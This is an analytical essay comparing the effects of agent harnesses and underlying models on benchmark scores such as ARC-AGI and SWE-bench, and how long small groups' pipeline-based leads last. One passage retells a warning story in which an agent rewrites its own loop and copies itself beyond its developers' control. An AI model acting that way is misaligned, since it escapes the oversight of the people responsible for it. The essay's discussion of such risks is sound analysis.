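The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper in every comparison. At maximum effort, it cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Each score comes from a single run, as ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* explains, but luck is very unlikely to account for gaps this large.

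Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see its past moves with brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way.

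Crediting this gain to a pipeline is a little odd, because the retained reasoning is the model's own work and OpenAI trains its models to have it available. The Standard harness removes this reasoning, which the model has in ordinary use, and the Provider Adapter restores it. ARC Prize removes it to compare all companies' models through one minimal interface.

Outside groups have improved the models they rent by more than this. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group of four at Duke University, gave coding agents a log of every action and every resulting board, which the agents can search with programs they write themselves. On the 25 public games, the log raised the scores of three frontier models by 18 points on average. Even without the log, the coding agents did much better than the benchmark's reference agent, which sees only the last three to five boards. OpenAI gives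 GPT-5.5's official score as 0.4%. In the Duke harness, with the log, it scored 41.2%. Since the log added at most 21 points to any of the three models, the coding agent must have scored at least 20% without it. The official figure may cover different games, but at least roughly half of the improvement seems to have come from using an ordinary coding agent.

Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports an even higher score. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Claude Opus 5 in a harness based on PRO-LONG and compares the result with the model's official 30.16%. The 99.95% covers 25 games, so it is almost certainly a score on the public set, whereas the official leaderboard uses ARC Prize's Semi-Private games, which outsiders cannot download. ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain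 the gap. But anyone can study the public games while building a harness, and Strands measured the score itself. The score is still plausible, because Fox and colleagues reached 97.4% on the same games with another Anthropic model, Fable 5, counting the better of two runs on each game.

Changing the model can change these scores just as much. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. In that harness, GPT-5.4 scored 41% on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 58%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official conditions, where Astra later reached 62.7%.

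### Finished harnesses often tie

Gaps are much smaller between harnesses that companies and open-source projects release for daily use. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Readers had doubted its results because it used its own plain harnesses, so in February 2026 it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared their time horizons with its earlier measurements. It also recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data to see how much the result depended on the choice of tasks.

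Claude Code beat ReAct, METR's simple loop, in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness, in 14.5%. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose moves before each action and others rate them. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the second favours Triframe.

The test was slightly unfair to the laboratories. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each laboratory's harness with whichever of its own suited the model. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more work when there was no user to reply. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex than plain GPT-5 does. It doubted that this model would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be sizeable.

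*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a laboratory's model works best in the laboratory's own harness, using 80 tasks from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, an independent one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The difference was 1.25 points in each case, but these estimates are imprecise. For Opus, the 95% interval runs from Anthropic's harness being 10 points worse to 7.5 points better.

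The Opus average also combines two large differences. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest tasks. If half of the tasks had come from contests, the same two differences would have given Anthropic's harness a lead of about 7 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The 80 tasks weren't a random sample. The two laboratories' systems had disagreed on 30% of them in an earlier round, compared with 9% of the full collection.

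Most comparisons of this kind omit a basic control, a second run of the same model in the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes this control for seven models and three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a second run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38.

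Harness effects did appear in particular pairings of harness and model. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on a larger set of tasks. The likely cause is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at that limit, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

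A much bigger comparison comes from Runta, which sells the isolated environments in which agents run, and its partner Baseten, which served the models for the test. According to Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, they ran 22 harness configurations with five models on 62 terminal tasks, four times each. Averaged over the models, pass rates ranged from 50.6% for the worst harness to 61.9% for the best. A different harness gave the best value for money with each model, and Codex went from cheapest per task with one model to sixteenth with another. Runta advises customers to consider a new harness whenever they change models. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it hosts such tests, but the independent studies also found that rankings change with the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found the same in more than 52,000 runs on six benchmarks.

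The gap between the best and worst of several harnesses always includes some luck. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, ran ten models in five harnesses each and found a typical gap of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness, with a maximum of 15.4. Liu and Han cite an earlier experiment in which the scores from ten identical runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Luck also affects which tasks a harness solves. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only 5 in all six. Six runs in one harness would also have solved partly different tasks, so these counts alone don't show that each harness is better at particular tasks. When Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably won, they found no more than chance would produce.

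### Where the large differences come from

Many of the largest gaps involve a harness that limited what the model could access. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, scores varied by 27.4 points with the choice of harness and by 29.4 with the choice of model. The two ranges are similar, but Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is about twice the range between harnesses.

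Memory has a similar effect, and *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) isolates it best. Lewis ran one open-weight model on 169 bug repairs in two versions of a harness. The first kept the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted in the model's context window. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, and prompted the model to change its approach when it kept repeating a failed command. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the first version solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With about 262,000 tokens, the results were close. The second version helps only when the model would otherwise run out of room, and most bug repairs fit easily into a window that large.

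The full record of a puzzle game can be too long for the official harness to keep. Each board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models use about one token per cell. Most of the Duke group's tests allowed up to 500 actions, which would produce about 2 million tokens if each action returned one board. The official harness has a limit of 175,000 characters, enough for only about 40 boards, so the agent depends heavily on what the harness keeps.

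Long tasks don't always produce a gap between harnesses, though. METR allowed Opus 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million, and still found no clear difference. Harnesses seem to perform differently on long tasks only if one of them loses information that the model needs later.

Training can also make a model's score depend on its harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models scored up to 29 points lower outside the harness their makers had tuned them for, while the scores of untuned models varied far less.

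Competent harnesses differ most in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the cheapest harness, Goose. The two took similar numbers of turns, so the difference must come from how much text each turn involves or how each harness counts it. Vats and Golev mention the counting themselves, and Arjmandi's study had an error of this kind. Its software counted some tokens twice, so the first version greatly overstated the cost of the independent harness. On the corrected figures, that harness cost 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's. Over a quarter of the money Anthropic charged was still missing from the usage records, so either the independent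 harness or Anthropic's could be the cheaper one, depending on which spent it.

Liu and Han calculated from list prices that the most expensive harness cost from a few per cent more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

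Runta's results seem to contradict the MIT analysis because the two measured different things. Runta attributes 92.8% of the variation in cost to the model and 2.3% to the harness. The list prices of its five models differ by a factor of 20 or more, so the model was bound to account for most of that variation. In the MIT analysis, Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed and examined the remaining differences in accuracy. For a small group that has already chosen a model, Runta's more useful finding is that the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5 times as much as the cheapest.

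### What each can claim

Several studies changed both the harness and the model, so it is possible to compare the two effects directly. The figures are differences in score, in percentage points:

| Study | Different harness, same model | Different model, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, cited by Liu and Han | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, cited by *Doc2Harness* | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Vats and Golev | 0 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
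| Arjmandi | 1.25 | 9.5, or 34.7 with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 |

The last row reverses the usual order because that study compares frontier models of similar standing. When models are nearly equal, most of the remaining difference comes from the harness. Arjmandi's row shows how much the choice of models matters. Three of the models in deepagents scored within 10 points of each other, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored far lower, partly because many of its runs crashed or ran out of time.

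The pipeline and the model have no fixed shares of the result, because the value of a harness depends on the model inside it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this roughly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning retained, and Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% under similar pairs of conditions. The lowest and highest scores are 85 points apart. The harness accounts for 25 of those points (29%) if it improves first, and 36 (42%) if the model does. The model's share is therefore between 58% and 71%, though this is probably a little too high because Astra played the easier set of games. The official harness was also unusually restrictive in this case.

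On ordinary programming tasks, when two harnesses both let the model see its files, run its code and remember its work, switching between them usually changes the score by a few points, about as much as chance does. Switching models changes it far more, unless the models are close in strength. On 445 SWE-bench tasks that Liu and Han scored, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed at most 71.5% in any of the three harnesses, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 93.1% on a slightly smaller set.

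Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 200 lines of code, does as well with Anthropic's best models as Anthropic's own product, so the laboratories have no clear lead in harnesses. For the same reason, a small group can't expect to get ahead with a slightly better general-purpose harness. It has more to gain from working on long or unusual tasks that ordinary harnesses handle badly, as the Duke group did with its log, or from doing the same work for much less money.

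These comparisons also show little about the effect of repeated sampling, because their harnesses mostly made one attempt at each task. When Brown and colleagues had a model attempt each bug 250 times, the share of bugs it fixed at least once more than tripled, a bigger change than any of the finished coding harnesses produced. Any group or laboratory with a reliable way to check the attempts can add that gain to the gain from its harness.

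## How long do small groups keep a lead won with another firm's model?

Small groups have several times beaten every frontier laboratory on a public test by building a pipeline around another firm's model. In the cases with clear dates, a laboratory overtook the group within two weeks of the result being published. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles that preceded the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

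### A test with a built-in check

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid, and no two puzzles share a rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

If the model writes its rule as a program, the pipeline can run the program on the puzzle's worked pairs and reject it if any output is wrong. This check can miss a wrong rule, because many rules fit all the pairs but give different outputs for the new grid. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a puzzle in which every worked pair has a red dividing line, while the new grids have a yellow or a green one. A program that looks for red passes the check but fails on the new grids.

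As with ARC-AGI-3, official scores come from a semi-private set, which has 120 puzzles. Systems usually score slightly higher on the 120 public puzzles. The leaderboard lists people at 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average tester solved at most 53% of them.

### Poetiq's three weeks

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Poetiq, which had six people when it entered the rankings. According to the news outlet Puck, they spent six months and $40,000 on hardware, though they had raised $45.8 million from investors. On 20 November 2025, the company announced a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize then tested it on the semi-private puzzles and reported that the system raised the model's score from 31% to 54% (ARC Prize, 2025).

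Google's Deep Think mode, in which Gemini uses far more computation for reasoning, scored 45% at 77.16 dollars per puzzle. Poetiq, a team of six, scored higher with the same model. Its system cost 30.57 dollars per puzzle, less than half as much, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

Poetiq published its solver. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes the loop, and the code that Hale (2025) uploaded shows how the system picks its answers:

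1. Several copies of the solver start at once, each with different random seeds.
2. Each copy has the model write a program for the puzzle, runs it on the worked pairs, and returns any errors to the model for another try.
3. The system groups the resulting programs by the answer they give for the new grid.
4. Answers from programs that pass every worked pair go to the top of the list, ordered by how many programs agree. Answers found only by failing programs come next, ordered by votes and then by how nearly the programs were right.

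Sampling, revision with outside feedback, checking and voting were all familiar methods already. The uploaded file dates from 30 October, three weeks before the announcement. With the software ready, Poetiq could add Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 within hours of their release, according to TechTalks. TechTalks also reports that the system averages fewer than two requests per problem, but that can hardly be true of the official run, which cost 38 times as much per puzzle as the model alone.

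ARC Prize published Poetiq's verified score on 5 December. On 11 December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The difference of 0.2 points is about a quarter of one puzzle out of 120, so the two systems tied on accuracy. Poetiq had clearly lost on price, because the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at 1.90 dollars per puzzle, about a sixteenth of what Poetiq's system cost.

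Poetiq then ran its system with GPT-5.2. By 25 December, after some changes to its prompt and code, it claimed to have measured a score of 75% on the public puzzles, at under 8 dollars per puzzle. Its first system had scored about 60% on those puzzles and 54% on the official ones, so the second might have scored about 70% on the official ones.

### Land's solver

The next official record went to Johan Land, an independent researcher who had been developing a solver with older models since the autumn. He submitted the final version on 15 December, four days after GPT-5.2 came out. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, 18.7 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. With 120 puzzles, luck typically moves a score by about four points either way, so the lead was too large to be luck, even though Land had only one official run.

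Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, starts from the idea that on a puzzle no laboratory's model can solve, the most common answer is probably wrong. The solver therefore tries to collect answers that differ from each other, and it doesn't simply take a vote:

1. It shows the puzzle to models in three forms. Eight attempts read the grids as text, ten see them as a picture, and eleven write a program. Most attempts use GPT-5.2, several use Gemini 3, and one uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.
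2. If the first eight attempts largely agree, it skips the other 21.
3. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads the full reasoning behind every attempt in a single prompt and names the two likeliest answers. A judge may also combine parts of several failed attempts into a new answer.
4. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the solver's two attempts.

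In one puzzle, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one attempt was right, so a vote would have missed the right answer. The judges found that the attempts differed only over what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two answers to cover both possibilities.

Land released the data from a run on the public puzzles, which contain 167 new grids because some puzzles have more than one. The solver got 128 right. For another 17, at least one attempt was right but the judges didn't choose it. Choosing answers by vote instead of with judges would have got 120 right, or 72%, which is far above what GPT-5.2 scored alone on the official set. So most of the gain seems to come from making many varied attempts. The judges add about five points and are still good value, since they account for only 13% of the cost.

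Some of Land's findings contradict common practice. Telling the model how to reason step by step made results worse on the hardest puzzles, because the attempts became more alike. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. Asking for a hint first and a solution second also narrowed the range of answers. This is only weak evidence against refinement loops such as Poetiq's, because Land didn't compare the two approaches at equal cost, and some of the code-writing attempts refine their own programs too.

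The official run also depended on OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize used a mode that stores no data, which switched off the tools the model uses to test its programs. OpenAI's service was also unstable at the time. Even in the public run, 84% of Land's requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and he thinks repeated requests probably explain why the official run cost twice as much per puzzle.

ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. By 12 February, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* had reported a score of 84.6%, verified by ARC Prize, for an upgraded Deep Think. The upgraded version cost $13.62 per puzzle, about a third of Land's price.

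### How long the leads lasted

A similar case occurred earlier on ARC-AGI-1, a previous version of the same test. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls that he took first place in December 2024 with 53.6% and that OpenAI's o3-preview beat his score two weeks later. o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. As his title suggests, Berman later took the top score again.

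| Builder and score | Who passed it | Time since the builder announced or submitted it | Time since the official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3-preview | not known | about 2 weeks |
| Poetiq, 54.0% | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 21 days | 6 days |
| Land, 72.9% | Google's upgraded Deep Think | 59 days | 9 days |

Land spent 50 of the 59 days waiting for his result. The full 59 days is the better measure of how long his system was ahead of anything a laboratory had published. But laboratories have models in-house before they announce them, so even 59 days may overstate his lead over what they could already do.

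Later in February, the AI company Imbue reported 95.1% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 88.1% by itself. Imbue's method keeps a collection of programs for each puzzle and has the model alter the better ones for up to 16 rounds. Confluence Lab claimed 97.9% the same week. Both groups' scores are for the public puzzles, so they can't be ranked against Deep Think's 84.6%. Imbue had asked for an official test, but ARC Prize had put new community entries on hold.

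### Mathematics and software security

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a case of catching up. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline around Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model anyone could pay to use. The model writes a proof and improves it. A separate prompt then has it list any errors in the proof, which it revises. The pipeline accepts a proof after it passes five checks in a row and stops if serious errors persist through ten rounds. Huang and Yang reported full proofs for five of the six problems. The evaluation project MathArena had the model attempt each problem 32 times without the pipeline and graded the best attempt. The model earned about 32% of the marks.

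OpenAI and Google had also solved five of the six problems, and they announced it first, by a few days at most. Both had used models that the public couldn't yet use, so Huang and Yang matched the laboratories' best unreleased systems with an older public model. Their grading was weaker, though. They judged their own proofs and published them for others to check, while the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Their first version also gave the model hints on two problems, such as to try induction, but they later removed the hints. By February 2026, Google listed gold-medal performance on the same Olympiad among Deep Think's results.

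In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams competed with systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest and planted flaws in widely used open-source software. According to DARPA, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

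The systems combined rented language models with older tools, such as programs that feed software random input until it crashes. A crash is good evidence of a flaw, and the tests that come with the software show whether a repair has broken anything else, so the field suits pipelines well. A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities won, and the security firm Trail of Bits came second. Neither is a frontier laboratory, though the winning team included part of a large company. The contest shows that outside groups can build the whole system when a laboratory supplies the model. No laboratory entered a system of its own, so the results don't show who was ahead or for how long.

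### Why the leads were so short

A rough calculation suggests that a good pipeline should stay ahead for much longer. Suppose the pipeline improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by *G* would (its compute-equivalent gain), and the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year. Ordinary progress then catches up after ln *G* / ln *g* years. If *G* is 10 and *g* is 5, the lead lasts about 1.4 years. If better algorithms triple the yearly growth factor to 15, it lasts about 10 months.

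The observed leads are much shorter than that. At the faster rate, Poetiq's 21-day lead implies a pipeline equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1.2, and Land's 59-day lead implies a factor of about 1.5. A pipeline with so small an effect seems unlikely to have taken Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, so the calculation probably leaves out several things that shorten a lead.

Laboratories also run pipelines, or build the same kind of search into the model's reasoning. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. A small group leads only by what its pipeline adds beyond the laboratory's. If the group's pipeline gives a tenfold gain and the laboratory's gives a fivefold gain, the group has a twofold advantage, which lasts only about three months at the faster rate.

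The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in steps as new models are released. OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.2 in the six days after Poetiq's official result, so it must have already been developing the model that ended the lead. How long such a lead lasts depends mostly on when laboratories release new models. Any laboratory can end it, including one whose model the group didn't use. Poetiq beat Google with Google's own model, and then OpenAI caught up. Land relied mainly on OpenAI's model and lost the record to Google.

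The frontier laboratories were watching ARC-AGI, and four of them reported scores on it with their new models in 2025. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2, a far bigger jump than on most other tests in the same announcement. ARC Prize noticed that Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to the right colours without being told the code, and concluded that the puzzles were well represented in its training data. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. A small group's lead might last much longer on a task that no laboratory measures, such as checking one insurer's claims.

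### Two readings of the same record

Berman, Poetiq and Land each took the top score on an ARC test cheaply. These repeated wins support the pipeline view if "first" means first to reach a given score. At the reported prices, a full official run of 120 puzzles cost about $3,700 for Poetiq's system and $4,700 for Land's. Small groups also benefit when a laboratory releases a new model, because they can move their pipelines to it almost at once. Land did this with GPT-5.2 in no more than four days.

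Supporters of the laboratory view can point out that each new high score came after a better model. Imbue used the same framework and prompts with three models and scored 34.0% with the open-weight Kimi K2.5, 61.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Kimi K2.5 score only equals what Gemini 3 Flash scores without a pipeline. A small group can therefore get one step ahead, but its score depends largely on the model it uses.

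The leads were also narrow in scope. GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor in programming, science questions and office work as well as puzzles. Land has no evidence that his solver helps with anything other than puzzles. Poetiq says that its solver is specific to these puzzles but that the larger system behind it is general. ARC Prize expects the laboratories to build general refinement methods into their own services, and accuracy on particular tasks to keep coming from outsiders with specialised knowledge and ways of checking results.

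I think the evidence favors frontier laboratories for broad ability and small groups that combine existing models for single tasks, but in both cases it comes from a biased sample.

 

Groups whose pipelines fall short rarely publish the attempt, so nobody knows how many failures there are for each success. ARC Prize's 2025 Kaggle contest is an exception because it counted everyone who entered. Of the 1,455 teams that competed under its tight computing limits, the best scored 24% on the private puzzles and the fifth-best 6.5%. Those limits made the contest much harder than the open leaderboard, where builders could rent any model, but the leaderboard has no comparable count of the people who tried.

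## Do better models make pipelines unnecessary?

In April 2023, some people expected cheap pipelines to take small groups most of the way to general AI. Enough time has passed to check their forecasts. Two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, had just come out. Each ran GPT-4 in a loop that split a goal into subtasks, worked on them, and prompted the model for the next step. BabyAGI took about three days to write, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code.

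Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) made ten quick predictions about such programs. Herd thought the loop would very likely make the model inside it far more capable. He expected an internet full of bots within a year, and then a "multilateral AGI world" in which anyone could start a crude general AI and have it run their social media or do something much worse. He said he was unsure of all this and admitted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone. But they had taken only days to write, so he thought improvements might come easily too.

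Participants in the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote a short story about the same movement. In it, thousands of specialised open-source agents form a network that handles many tasks more efficiently than the laboratories' big models. The laboratories fear falling behind and race to build AGI. One small group then writes an agent that can change its own loop, and the agent copies itself beyond the group's control. The participants meant the story as a warning, not a forecast. They said it would be implausible if early agents disappointed their users and the excitement faded.

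The excitement did fade, because models in 2023 made too many mistakes to work alone for long. McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that putting such a model in a loop mostly amplified its errors. The successful products of the next two years, such as the code editor Cursor, put a person back in charge and used the model to speed up their work. The first version of the coding agent Devin tried full autonomy again and succeeded about 15% of the time in a test by the company Answer.AI.

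Agents that people could leave alone for a while arrived in 2025. McAteer credits the change to Claude Code, a laboratory's product, and says engineers noticed around Christmas of that year that agents worked. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, found the cause hard to identify because the harnesses, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed at about the same time.

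Herd was therefore too early, but not entirely wrong. Anyone can now start an agent, and "crude general AI" is a loose enough standard that some of today's agents might meet it. His least accurate idea was that a good loop would supply most of the ability. Around the end of 2024, Herd attributed the slower progress to two problems. Models reasoned step by step less well than he had expected, because people rarely write down all the steps of their thinking, so training text contains few examples. Agents also struggled to read web pages until models could see them as pictures. Laboratories fixed both problems by training better models.

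His third reason is more favorable to the pipeline view. Developers had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents, so progress on agents may have been slow partly because developers had put less effort into them. He still thought agents would probably be the first transformative AI systems.

### Absorption

Herd's first reason is an example of absorption, in which a newer model does unaided what earlier models needed a pipeline to do. Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, makes the general argument in remarks that Latent Space quotes. Before reasoning models, developers put a lot of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it, but they can give a reasoning model just the question. Brown thinks the old scaffolding often makes a reasoning model's answers worse, and he expects better models to replace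 today's scaffolds too.

A pipeline might call a model once for a plan, again for an answer, and twice more to find and correct mistakes. A reasoning model does this work in one call by writing a long train of thought before it answers. In training, it attempts many problems with known answers, and the developer's software strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. If planning or checking helps, the model tends to do more of it, without anyone writing a prompt for each step.

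Models have also taken over some of the harness's other jobs. According to McAteer, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its own history. Earlier harnesses used their own rules to do this. As models learn such things, developers can delete instructions. McAteer cites Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said that the company had recently removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Boris Cherny's description of Claude Code as the thinnest possible wrapper fits this account. But Claude Code still has its loop, tools and permission rules, so the shorter prompt shows only that the model needs fewer instructions.

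People on this side of the debate often cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually worked better. A hand-written plan for how a model should reason looks like the kind of knowledge he had in mind. Land's puzzle solver is a small example, because telling the models how to reason made results worse on the hardest puzzles.

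But Sutton named learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation. A pipeline that makes a thousand attempts and tests each one is doing search. His argument therefore counts against pipelines that prescribe how a model thinks and in favour of pipelines that generate and check many answers. Sutton also doesn't specify who should do the searching. A laboratory can build search into its product, as Google did with Deep Think, but a small group with a good test can search too.

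Brown also expected model routers to disappear once there was a single unified model. This prediction looks less convincing, because the main reason for routing is price. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol but recommends Sol or GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding. As long as a laboratory sells several models at different prices, someone has to choose among them or write software that does.

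### What a better model leaves to do

Models absorb the work of pipelines one task at a time, and people give better models harder tasks. AISafety.info describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind pipeline that found new solutions to the cap set problem, a central problem in combinatorics. A model that could answer ordinary mathematics questions without help still needed a pipeline to find those solutions. McAteer describes the cycle as train, absorb, shed and repeat. On this account, each pipeline is useful only for a short time, but people always need new ones for harder tasks.

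The tasks do get harder. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, has reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one. According to Cognition, models still struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

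Harder tasks don't necessarily help people who write pipelines, though. The scores of the six models Cognition compared spanned 7.6 points on the old benchmark and 21.6 points on the new one. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. These scores don't directly measure the effect of harnesses, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter more when the work gets harder.

Private information gives outsiders a more durable role. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani complains that engineers blame the model for a mistake and wait for the next version, when the cause is often something the agent had no way of knowing. If the agent didn't know a company's convention, someone can write it in a file for the agent to read. Jerry Liu makes a similar case in his post on the harness. He thinks the value people get from AI, especially from general-purpose tools, is limited mainly by their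 skill in choosing what the model reads and arranging its work.

Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* gives an example of such knowledge. The data company's main repository has 43 million lines of code, and part of the system keeps most of its tests in one shared place, far from the code they test. A model could not learn this from public training data. But an agent with a command line can search for the tests, and one sentence in a file would make the search unnecessary. The knowledge is still valuable, but very little software may be needed to deliver it.

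Permissions and checks also have to stay outside the model. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a customer database has to work when the model makes a mistake, so it can't depend on the model's judgement. In McAteer's words, "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." He expects that the harness will mainly come to manage how agents interact with people, and predicts that by August 2027 every company building agents will offer settings that control when an agent may interrupt its user and what it may decide alone.

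Downstream developers can build a business on all this without necessarily building the most capable systems. A permission rule makes an agent safer to use but no better at mathematics or programming. A good check does make a system more capable, and it would still help with a better model as long as that model sometimes fails.

Defenders of the harness also point to its measured effects. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the harness and the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness helps about as much as choosing the best model. In Harness-Bench, which McAteer cites, one model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on the same 106 tasks in different harnesses. McAteer concludes that half the agent is the harness. The 24-point range can't show that, because it depends on how bad the worst harness was and doesn't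 measure what another model would have scored. It also doesn't show whether the range is shrinking as models improve, as the absorption argument predicts.

### Do stronger models gain less?

In November 2026, the blogger micjm tried to test that prediction in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, using results from Ramp, a company that sells business software. Ramp had run models on programming tasks in their native harnesses and in a generic one that gives the model only a command line. These are the three largest and the three smallest losses from switching to the generic harness. The index is a general measure of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

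| Model | Index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
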